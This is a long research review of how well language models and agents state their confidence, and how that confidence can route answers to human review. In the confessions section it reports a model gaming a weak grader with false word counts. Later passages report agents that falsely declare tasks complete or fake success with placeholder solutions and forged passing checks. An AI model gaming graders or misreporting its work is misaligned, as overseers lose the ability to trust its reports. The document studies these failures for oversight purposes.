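If reviewers need answers ranked by confidence, training could reward a good ranking directly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR). Each training step takes 32 responses to each of 48 questions and sorts all 1,536 by stated confidence. A right answer earns a reward that increases with its confidence rank, and a wrong answer at the same rank loses that amount. With only five answers, the amounts from lowest to highest confidence would be 0.20, 0.45, 0.78, 1.28 and 2.28, so a wrong answer ranked highest would lose over eleven times as much as one ranked lowest.

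Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the modified HotPotQA questions with RLSR, RLCR and RLVR, then compared the 10% of answers in which each model was most confident. RLSR's were right 66.0% of the time, RLCR's 53.5% and RLVR's 45.5%. RLSR had an ECE of 0.24, compared with 0.05 for RLCR, so this is another case in which better ranking came with worse calibration. RLSR's average confidence was 0.89 on questions that all three models got right and 0.52 on questions that all three got wrong. RLCR's averages were 0.45 and 0.39.

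Tan and colleagues point out that RLSR's reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Like the improper rule in the section on incentives, it favours claiming certainty in every answer that is more likely right than wrong. If the model learned to exploit this fully, those answers would tie in the ranking. The weights are also smallest at the bottom of the ranking, which a team with a small review budget depends on. RLSR therefore seems better suited to choosing a few answers to release than to choosing a few to check.

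Luo and colleagues tested the first of these uses on MedQA, with models trained only on HotPotQA. The models got 57% to 59% of the questions right, and the aim was for at least 75% of the accepted answers to be right. The researchers chose each model's threshold on 1,272 questions and applied it to 1,273 others. The RLVR model never reached the target, because even its most confident answers were right only 66.6% of the time. RLCR reached it on the first set but fell to 72.2% on the second. RLSR got 78.9% on both sets, but it accepted only 3% of the answers and would have left the rest for people to review.

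These percentages come from very few answers. RLSR accepted about 38 test answers and got 8 wrong, and RLCR accepted about 18 and got 5 wrong. By the exact binomial bound from the theory section, 8 errors in 38 answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 35%, so the result doesn't certify that RLSR meets the 25% target.

Mao, Durand and colleagues (2026) also build the hand-off into training in *SelectLLM*, but through fine-tuning. Their method optimises performance on the questions the model chooses to answer, balanced against how many it answers. They report better abstention than standard baselines on TriviaQA, CommonsenseQA and a medical benchmark, with accuracy still high.

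### Rewarding a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a written confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a test can therefore earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

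On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all responses. The share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be 22% if it broke them in 20% of its responses, and about 7% if it broke them in 60%.

OpenAI also trained a model to write sentences of set lengths, using a weak grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have twelve words, and the grader accepted more and more of these wrong answers. The same grader scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the rule.

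Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* by comparing the chances of reward. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, cheating is more likely to be rewarded. But if a false confession fools the grader 50% of the time and a true one convinces it 90% of the time, honesty is more likely to be rewarded. A true confession is easy to check because it points to the fault, so the grader doesn't have to search the whole answer. The result comes from a small proof of concept, and faults are unusually easy to verify in a task where the words can be counted.

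Admitting a likely error is harder for two reasons. First, a model that adds a false word count has evidence of the fault in its own reasoning, but a model that gives the wrong date for a contract may have no evidence of the error. Barak and colleagues found that most failures to confess came from this kind of genuine confusion, so confessions would probably miss self-consistent errors, which repeated sampling also misses. Second, the report is harder to check. A grader can confirm that a sentence has eleven words, but it can't tell from one wrong answer whether a stated confidence of 70% was honest. Judging that takes many graded answers and a proper scoring rule.

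Confessions also contain yes-or-no judgements, which don't rank the answers for review. Training made these judgements more definite. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version more often said outright that it had failed an objective, and less often that it was unsure. Each confession also lists uncertainties, which might help with ranking, but the grader rewards the list for being complete, not for matching an error rate. A confession would therefore work best as a separate trigger for reviewing broken instructions and shortcuts, alongside a confidence score for ordinary mistakes.

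The rewards would also stop being separate if developers used confessions to choose which training answers experts grade. An answer that fooled the weak grader would lose its reward once an expert saw it, so the model would again gain by not confessing. In the same way, a reward for approval undoes the incentive to report true confidence that a proper scoring rule creates.

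## Tests on questions harder than the training data

Teams most need expert review on the questions a model answers worst, but they usually have the fewest graded answers for those questions. A law firm may have thousands of graded answers about contract dates and almost none about a new statute. If it sets a review threshold using the contract questions and applies it to questions about the statute, the guarantees described earlier no longer apply, because they assume that new questions come from the same source as the graded ones.

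### How a threshold set on easy questions fails

Suppose a model gets 90% of 1,000 easy questions right. The team picks a confidence threshold that releases 800 answers, 40 of them wrong, which meets its 5% error target. The model then gets only 45% of 1,000 harder questions right, but its confidence barely changes, so the same threshold releases 780 answers. Only 450 of the 1,000 answers are right, so at least 330 of the released answers are wrong. The error rate among released answers is 42% if the model's confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one, and about 55% if the ranking is random.

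At $100 per error, those 330 errors cost $33,000, while reviewing all 1,000 answers would cost $5,000. A fixed budget of 200 reviews also does badly, because even with a perfect ranking, reviewers would catch only 200 of the 550 errors. The hard questions need more reviews, and the team can find that out only by grading some of the answers.

A model can stay confident on harder questions even when it gets most of them wrong. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4o got 97% of the SciQ school science questions right, with an average stated confidence of 92%. On 86 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, it got only 36% right, with an average confidence of 86%. A team with a 5% error target could have released every science answer without review, but if it had done the same with the logic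 puzzles, 64% of the released answers would have been wrong.

### Early transfer tests

The trained predictor in the section on benchmark tests sees only the question and outputs what Kadavath and colleagues call P(IK), the probability that "I know". To train it, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The training loss is therefore lowest when the predictor outputs two-thirds, the model's success rate on that question.

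On unfamiliar tasks, this predictor could rank questions well and still be poorly calibrated. After training on trivia alone, it ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its Brier score was 0.19. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training cut the Brier score to 0.04, while the AUROC rose only slightly, to 0.99. On Lambada, the trivia-trained predictor gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score was 0.43, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by predicting 50% every time.

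The errors were mostly underconfidence, which leads to unnecessary reviews but lets few mistakes through. More varied training didn't reliably preserve that caution. On GSM8K, which Kadavath and colleagues kept out of every training mix, training on four tasks instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.75 but made the predictor overconfident instead of underconfident. A team using a fixed confidence threshold would have released more errors after this change, even though the ranking of answers improved.

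In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) asked how many graded answers a team needs. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, to fine-tune six open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters to predict whether an answer was right. Their main test was MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, with the answer options removed so the models had to write their own answers.

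Training on about 1,000 graded examples was enough to beat the simpler signals, and the gains shrank after about 5,000. Grading 1,000 examples would cost $5,000 at $5 per review. Kapoor and colleagues greatly improved calibration by adding a training penalty for drifting too far from the original model's predictions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716.

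They then tested three kinds of change:

- Subject. The training data contained almost no social science, but the confidence scores worked about as well there as in other subjects.
- Format. Scores trained on multiple-choice questions carried over to written answers, though less easily than the other way round. A probe on the model's fixed activations didn't make that jump well.
- Solvability. On questions with no known answer, the fine-tuned models gave lower confidence than the untrained methods did.

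None of these changes isolates difficulty. A new subject can be as easy as the old one, and the training data already covered a wide range of questions because it came from 16 benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues also found that the models had partly learned which questions tend to be answered incorrectly. When they trained a predictor on labels from the real answers but swapped in incorrect answers, it still did about as well as a probe, though clearly worse than the properly trained version. A predictor that relies on which kinds of questions have led to errors before could fail on a kind that hasn't yet.

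### Overconfidence that grows with difficulty

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models released in 2024 and 2025 for this effect, using five existing tests and a new one. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on SciQ and on SAT reading questions, and many were very overconfident on logic puzzles.

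The paper points out a weakness in its comparison across tests. Suppose a model can't tell hard questions from easy ones, and states 80% confidence on all of them because it gets 80% right overall. It will look underconfident by 15 points on the easy questions, where it is right 95% of the time. It will look overconfident by 30 points on the hard ones, where it is right half the time, even though it is not overconfident overall. Statisticians call this pattern regression to the mean, and Michael and colleagues call it the simplest explanation of the same effect in people.

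Their new test, LifeEval, varies the difficulty directly. It gives a person's sex and minimum age, and asks the model to guess the person's age at death and state its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers could measure difficulty without using the models' results. At a radius of one year, the models stated 34.2% confidence on average and the true probability was 9.6%. At 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

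The models differed greatly in how much their confidence responded to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured this as the slope at which overconfidence rose as the best achievable score fell. A slope of 1 means confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, and 0 means it responds fully. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.604 for GPT-4o. It averaged 0.73 for six chat models and 0.17 for five reasoning models, although both groups guessed ages about equally well.

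Some of the reasoning models' advantage may come from memory. In an automated check, half of o3's responses and over 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed strong signs of using specific figures from the life tables. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no such signs and still had a slope of 0.18. The hard-easy effect remained when the researchers used only responses without these signs.

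Whether a model's overconfidence on hard questions comes from statistical noise or a general tendency to overstate its confidence makes little difference to the review threshold, because the answers pass it either way. The cause does affect the remedy. Lowering every score would correct the overconfidence on hard questions but make the model even more underconfident on easy ones. Only a signal that responds to difficulty would correct both problems.

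Models aren't always overconfident on very hard questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested fifteen models and one person, includes questions designed to be unknowable. Models usually gave these a confidence of 25%, the level of a random guess among four options, but were right far more often than that. The person got 70.5% of all the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.105, almost the same as the best model's 0.103. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% right but didn't have the best Brier score.

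### CALIBER: confidence before and after reasoning

Training might teach a model to notice when a question is hard. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained two Cohere models to state their confidence twice, once after reading the question and once after reasoning and answering. The first number should be the model's chance of solving the question, and the second the chance that the answer it gave is right.

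The two confidence scores therefore have different training targets. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and six are right. The first score's target is 0.75 on all eight attempts, while the second's is 1 on the six right attempts and 0 on the two wrong ones. For each score, the model earns 1 minus the squared difference between the score and its target. It also earns one point for a right answer and one for following the format.

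Training all of this at once didn't work. The first number has the same target for every attempt at a question, so when the model states nearly the same number each time, the rewards hardly differ and training has little to reinforce. The early scores then collapsed to a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training only the first number for 400 steps on the smaller model and 100 on the larger, then adding the other rewards. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which had caused overconfidence in the gene-forecasting experiment.

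The training questions were 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The test questions were held-out problems of the same kind and questions from GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table compares the models before and after calibration training, using the second confidence number.

| Test | Model size | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
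| Mathematics | 7B | 78.0% | 0.208 | 0.028 | 0.644 | 0.806 |
| Mathematics | 30B | 81.7% | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.609 | 0.797 |
| GPQA | 7B | 38.2% | 0.419 | 0.093 | 0.584 | 0.585 |
| GPQA | 30B | 58.0% | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 63.0% | 0.276 | 0.082 | 0.763 | 0.809 |
| TriviaQA | 30B | 57.0% | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.597 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5.0% | 0.720 | 0.296 | 0.592 | 0.669 |
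| SimpleQA | 30B | 4.9% | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.583 | 0.673 |

The smaller model's accuracy on GPQA was half its accuracy on mathematics, as in the threshold example. A version that Finlay and colleagues trained only for correctness scored 78.9% on mathematics and 38.6% on GPQA. Its ECE almost equalled its error rate on both, so it stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every answer. CALIBER avoided this overconfidence, with an ECE of only 0.093 on GPQA, but its AUROC there was the same as before the training. The smaller model had learned to lower its confidence on unfamiliar science questions without getting any better at picking out the wrong answers. Its Brier score of 0.246 was slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have got by stating 38.2% confidence every time.

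The larger model improved on both measures on GPQA, so scale may help. But a simpler method ranked answers slightly better than CALIBER for both models on GPQA and TriviaQA. This method asks for one confidence score after the answer and trains that score towards the group's success rate. Its calibration was worse than CALIBER's, so it suits a fixed review budget better than a fixed threshold.

Finlay and colleagues say that the SimpleQA results should be read separately, because every method got only about 5% of the questions right and the scores depend on few right answers. Ranking answers for review also helps little at that accuracy. Out of 1,000 answers, 950 would be wrong, so 200 random reviews would find about 190 errors and a perfect ranking would find 200. The useful decision for an overseer is whether to release any answers at all. CALIBER was also poorly calibrated on this test.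 Its average confidence must have been roughly 35% for the smaller model and 45% for the larger, and a constant forecast of 5% would have had a Brier score of 0.048, much better than CALIBER's 0.163 and 0.214.

To test whether matching the targets mattered, the researchers swapped them, so that the first number's target was the single answer's correctness and the second's was the group's success rate. On the three unfamiliar tests, the swapped version had a higher ECE in all six comparisons. For the larger model on GPQA, it was 0.143, compared with 0.025 for the original version. AUROC changed little, rising in some comparisons and falling in others, so matching the targets mostly improved calibration. Finlay and colleagues suggest that stating a chance of success first makes the model assess how hard the question is, but they haven't tested that explanation directly.

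### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known test of confidence on very hard questions. It has 2,500 questions by subject experts in mathematics, science and the humanities. It measures calibration by the root-mean-square (RMS) error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers. Its figures aren't directly comparable with the ECEs above. For example, if two equal groups have gaps of 0.1 and 0.7, the ECE is 0.4 and the RMS error is 0.5.

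*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported RMS calibration errors above 70% for every model tested at launch. The models got most questions wrong but were still confident. By autumn 2026 calibration was better but uneven, and more accurate models were not always better calibrated. On the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the most accurate entry got 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39%. The next two had almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but calibration errors of 20% and 51%. The first of these had an average confidence of at most 67%, while the other's could have been as high as 97%.

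The figures for named models are a little older. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale's results from February 2026, with calibration errors of 46% for Claude Opus 4.6, 49% for GPT-5 Pro and 67% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. The leaderboard also lists Anthropic's newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, at 46.1% accuracy, but gives no calibration figure for it.

The way the organisers chose the questions exaggerates the overconfidence, especially at launch. They rejected any question that leading models could answer, and only about 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this filter. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to 100 questions and gets 90 right. If the organisers keep only the 10 it got wrong, it scores 0% with 90% confidence and looks extremely overconfident. This is an extreme form of the artefact that Michael and colleagues warn about. Later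 models weren't part of the original filter, which may explain some of the improvement.

Newer models can be overconfident on less extreme questions too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers 90% to 100% confidence. Its average confidence was about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. With a 90% confidence threshold for skipping review, a team would have released around 180 errors for every 1,000 answers. Claude Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence levels and was only mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

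### Lost calibration and lost ranking

Many of these tests measured only calibration, so they don't show whether confidence still ranks right answers above wrong ones. The leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam reports no AUROC, and neither does the study by Michael and colleagues. Both show that thresholds set on easier questions can fail badly. But a model with an RMS calibration error of 80% could still have given its few right answers the highest confidence, and a new cutoff would then make its confidence useful for choosing which answers to review. Kalai and colleagues point out that good calibration doesn't guarantee useful ranking either, since a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

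The studies that measured both calibration and ranking found that calibration degrades more easily, but that ranking often gets worse too. P(IK) kept its ranking on arithmetic but lost its calibration, and it lost much of both on Lambada and the word problems. CALIBER kept fairly good calibration on GPQA with both models, but the smaller model's ranking declined, with AUROC falling from 0.806 on mathematics to 0.585 on GPQA. CalibSFT, from the previous section, improved calibration on new questions but made ranking worse.

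A team that grades some of the hard answers can adjust its threshold to make up for poor calibration, but this won't help if the model's confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. A calibration correction sometimes carries over between tests. When Kadavath and colleagues tested a model trained with RLHF, softening its probabilities by the same factor largely fixed its calibration on three different evaluations. For a choice between two options, that factor turns 99% into about 86%. But if the AUROC on the hard questions is 0.585, the team needs a different signal, or enough reviewers to check nearly everything.

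### Questions nobody can grade

All of these tests need an answer key or some other way to decide which answers are right. Answer keys written by experts become unreliable near the limits of the experts' knowledge. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that around 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam could be wrong. If 30% of a key's answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly with 100% confidence would have a measured accuracy of 70% and a calibration error of 30%.

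Some tests don't need an answer key. LifeEval uses known frequencies, so it can score confidence without knowing when any one person died. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asks models to prove 398 research-level results in theoretical computer science and compares their stated confidence with whether a verifier accepts each proof. These methods work for actuarial questions and proofs, but not for judging whether a drug programme is worth funding or whether a long safety analysis has missed something, which may be what a team wants its experts for.

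Questions with no known answer, like those Kapoor and colleagues used, can't test confidence scores on answers nobody can yet check either. Doubt is the right response to those questions, so low confidence counts as a success. When an answer exists but nobody can yet check it, a low score might be appropriate caution and a high one might reflect real knowledge. Without grades, no one can compute calibration or AUROC. An overseer can measure how both change as gradable questions get harder and extrapolate from there, but the smaller CALIBER model's flat AUROC on GPQA shows how quickly scores can stop separating right answers from wrong ones while calibration still looks acceptable.

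## Tests on agents that carry out long tasks

An agent is a language model that repeatedly takes an action, such as opening a file or searching the web, reads the result and chooses the next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A reviewer then receives the finished work, such as a patch (a set of changes to a program's code), and a single confidence score has to cover every step that led to it.

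Scores for individual steps don't combine easily into a score for the whole run. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, 36% of its runs contain no error. That share is 95% if the errors all fall in the same few runs, and zero if no two errors ever fall in the same run. A score of 95% for each step is perfectly calibrated in all three cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a review of this research, states that each step builds on the agent's earlier output, so errors are correlated and step-level calibration gives limited information about the run.

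The agent's actions also determine what it finds out. An agent that never opens the file containing the bug may see nothing to make it doubt its patch. For this reason, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* that one final score can't show where a run went wrong.

Repeating the whole task is expensive too. In the tests in *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026), one attempt by Claude 4.5 Sonnet to fix a bug cost $3.26 on average and five attempts cost $16.31, enough to pay for three reviews at the $5 price used in the earlier examples.

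### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked three leading models of the time to predict whether their own agents would succeed. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software problems whose solutions change 107 lines across four files on average. A patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

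A second agent running on the same model gave each estimate. Before the work, it saw only the task and the code. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, it saw the run so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. An "adversarial" version also saw the finished patch, but with a prompt to look for bugs before giving a probability. None of these agents could run code.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate, before | After | Adversarial | AUROC, before | After | Adversarial |
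|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Every average estimate was far too high. A constant forecast equal to the model's success rate would have had a better (lower) Brier score than any of the estimates; for Claude, it would have scored 0.20, while the best estimate scored 0.26. A team that merged every patch rated at 70% or more would have merged 72% of the wrong patches after the ordinary review and 45% after the adversarial one.

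The estimates also did a poor job of ranking successes above failures, so using them to choose a fixed number of patches for review would have helped little. Seeing the finished patch seemed to make the ranking slightly worse. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it wasn't sure which setting the browser engine expected. After reading a plausible patch, it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The sample is small, with only 22 to 35 successes per model, and the 95% interval for GPT's AUROC before the work runs from 0.50 to 0.75. None of the differences between the before and after estimates is statistically significant.

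The confidence estimates made during the work fell steadily on both successful and failed runs. Claude's average went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly further on the runs that succeeded. An overseer who stopped runs when confidence dropped would have stopped good work along with bad. Only Gemini's estimates became better at separating successes from failures, with an AUROC that rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

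The adversarial prompt raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52, and its benefit depended on the model. It lowered GPT's estimates by 0.11 on correct patches and 0.12 on wrong ones, which did not improve the ranking. Fitting a correction to the ordinary estimates gave a lower ECE (0.01 compared with 0.30) and needed no extra review. For Claude, the prompt lowered estimates by 0.16 on wrong patches and 0.08 on correct ones, which suggests that it did find some real faults. On one task, the ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a one-line fix was correct, but the fix failed. The adversarial reviewer traced the data further, found that a later function would still drop the new field, and estimated 25%.

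Agreement between models was also a poor sign that their predictions were right. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Five attempts at the same bug

Mehta tested whether repeated runs reveal errors. Four models each attempted 50 tasks five times. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in Python projects. Mehta recorded whether each run submitted a patch and whether the patch passed the project's tests.

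| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Tasks with five patches, all wrong | Share of failed runs on those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 | 80% |

The fourth column is the coding equivalent of self-consistent errors on questions. One task was to remove a few lines in Astropy, an astronomy library, that silently converted a user's data. Claude and GPT-5 both misread it as a request to add a warning and keep the old behaviour, and all five patches from each model failed.

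Mehta's claim that the wrong patches for a task are nearly identical has weaker support than the finding that they are all wrong. Their text overlapped by 0.18 to 0.39 on a scale where 1 is identical. Mehta compared this with an overlap of 0.01 between patches for unrelated tasks, but any two patches to the same code would look alike by that standard. Mehta also gives the average similarity of patches over all tasks, apparently on the same scale. For GPT-5 it is 0.29, against 0.27 for the repeated failures. If the scales match, GPT-5's wrong patches were no more alike than its patches in general, and an overseer couldn't have used similarity to choose which ones to check.

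Gemini's failures were easier to spot because it often submitted nothing. Half its runs failed, and 30% of all its runs ended without a patch, so about 60% of its failures could be found without a confidence score. GPT-5 always submitted a patch. In a separate test, Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started, so the right response was to change nothing. GPT-5 recognised this in 40% of its runs, and all four models edited code that was already correct in most of their runs. Asking the agents to state their understanding of the bug first hardly changed how many bugs they fixed.

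Newer models also tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. In *SWE-Together* (2026), which ran each of 109 coding tasks twice, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of runs but passed both runs on only 52% of tasks. So it passed exactly one run on about 22% of tasks and neither on about 26%, which means roughly 70% of its failed runs were on tasks where the other run failed too. *SWE-Nexus* (2026) found that, averaged across 12 models, allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of its hard tasks solved from 7.4% to 10.2%. If each attempt had an independent 7.4% chance of success, four attempts would have solved about 26%.

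### Research agents know more at the end

A small test of using confidence to trigger human review covered 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' stated confidence was a useful signal on three question-answering benchmarks but of little value on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Both models are well behind current ones, and the author trusts the difference between the kinds of task more than the exact figures.

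The confidence that a web-searching agent states when it finishes can be a good guide to whether its answer is correct. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer hard research questions, using up to 80 tool calls per question and stating a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. The final confidence score had an average AUROC of 0.85 for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, it also beat ten measures of disagreement across eight complete runs, for both models included in that comparison. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, one version of semantic entropy did better than the final score.

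The same scores were nearly useless earlier in a run. Halfway through, no signal averaged an AUROC above 0.60, and none reached 0.70 even 90% of the way through. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. An agent's confidence in a line of search that it later abandons has little bearing on the final answer. On BrowseComp, 87% of runs included at least one explicit change of approach, and the average was 8.5 per run.

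A review threshold separated failures from successes better at the end of a run than halfway through. Flagging every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point would have caught 96% of the failures, but only because it would have flagged nearly every run. Of the flagged runs, 64% failed, compared with 62% of all runs. At the end of the run, the same threshold would have caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the flagged runs had failed. Final confidence was still too high, averaging 65% when only 31% of runs succeeded.

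Confidence was more informative during command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that commands change the files an agent works on, so it can't abandon an approach as freely as it can in a web search. These agents could also run commands and see the output, unlike the reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues. That may explain part of the gap between the two studies, though the models and tasks also differed.

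Feedback from tests, error messages and users exposes many mistakes that agents miss. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that software agents overlooked their mistakes in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet solved 72% of tasks because a failing test or an error message exposed the fault. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs. False claims of completion made up 44% to 52% of failures when only the agent controlled the system, but 3% when a simulated customer could check the result.

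### Scores for single steps

An overseer who wants to interrupt a run needs a confidence score at each step, and training can improve those scores. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes agents trained on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. After each group of attempts at a task, a proper scoring rule compared the agent's confidence at every step with whether that attempt succeeded. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, early scores ranked runs more accurately by their chance of success, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

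Most of the gain came from recognising hard tasks. From its first step, the trained agent could predict which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at distinguishing failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. Recognising hard tasks is enough to decide which tasks to give to a person, but not which of five attempts to keep.

He and colleagues found something similar in 499 runs in which agents searched code for the files related to a problem. They restarted runs from intermediate points to see how much the outcome varied, and the variation depended mainly on the task, not the step. They couldn't attribute the outcome to individual steps with a reasonable amount of computation. When they asked a model to read the record and name the step to blame, its choice depended on whether it could see the later steps. Reviewers therefore have reason to be cautious about checking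 only the step that such a model picks.

### Later models

Self-assessment has changed in the newest models, but not always in the same direction. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to rebuild programs from a compiled copy and its documentation, then score their own work from 0 to 100. Hidden tests gave the real score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high on average, and their ratings had little relation to how well they did on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol was also overconfident, rating itself in the mid-90s on several runs that scored below 50%.

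Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. It estimated 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. Using one review threshold for both newer models would therefore send too much of Opus 5's work to people and too little of Sol's. But Opus 5 and Sol both guessed around 70% on the source code of PHP, a programming language, and actually scored 7% and 14.5%. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call the study preliminary, and it does not report AUROC.

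When a web agent declares a task finished, it is claiming to have succeeded. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested such claims on websites that the researchers had altered to cause trouble. Four of six text-based agents declared completion in 99% to 100% of runs, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 declared completion in only about 65% of runs, but 55% and 58% of those runs had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and stopped without checking the order.

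### When the tests are wrong

Both of the coding studies count a patch as right if it passes the project's tests. Some tests reject good patches because they expect one particular solution, and others accept bad patches because they don't check enough. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, cites a note by the evaluation organisation METR whose title makes the second point: *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to the code.)

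Tests that reject good patches make agents look more overconfident than they are, just as the faulty answer keys in the previous section do for question-answering models. They also make an agent's ranking of its patches look worse. Suppose 40 of 100 patches are right and the agent ranks all 40 above the other 60. If the tests reject 10 of the good ones at random, the measured AUROC falls from 1 to about 0.93. The repeated failures Mehta reports may include a few cases like this, since 8 of the 50 tasks were not solved by any model.

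But tests that reject good patches can't plausibly explain all of the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate of 73% to have been right, 38 of the 65 patches that failed the tests would have had to be good. Any bad patches that the tests accepted would raise the measured success rate above the true one, making the overconfidence look smaller than it is.

Many long tasks have no tests, and agents may behave differently on them. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, agents sometimes faked success by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check, most often on open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check.

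## Experiments that spend a label budget during training

RLVR usually needs a correct answer for every training question. Suppose a team has 17,000 mathematics questions and its experts can answer only a fifth of them. At each training step, the policy answers each question in a batch several times. The team must use only those samples to decide which questions to send to the experts and how to reward the answers to the others.

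### Letting the samples vote

In the extreme case, experts label nothing. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had the policy answer each question 64 times and treated the most common answer as correct. Each of the 32 samples kept for training earned one point if it matched that answer and zero otherwise. The training questions were the benchmark questions themselves, without the answers.

This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, where it nearly matched the same model trained on the true answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

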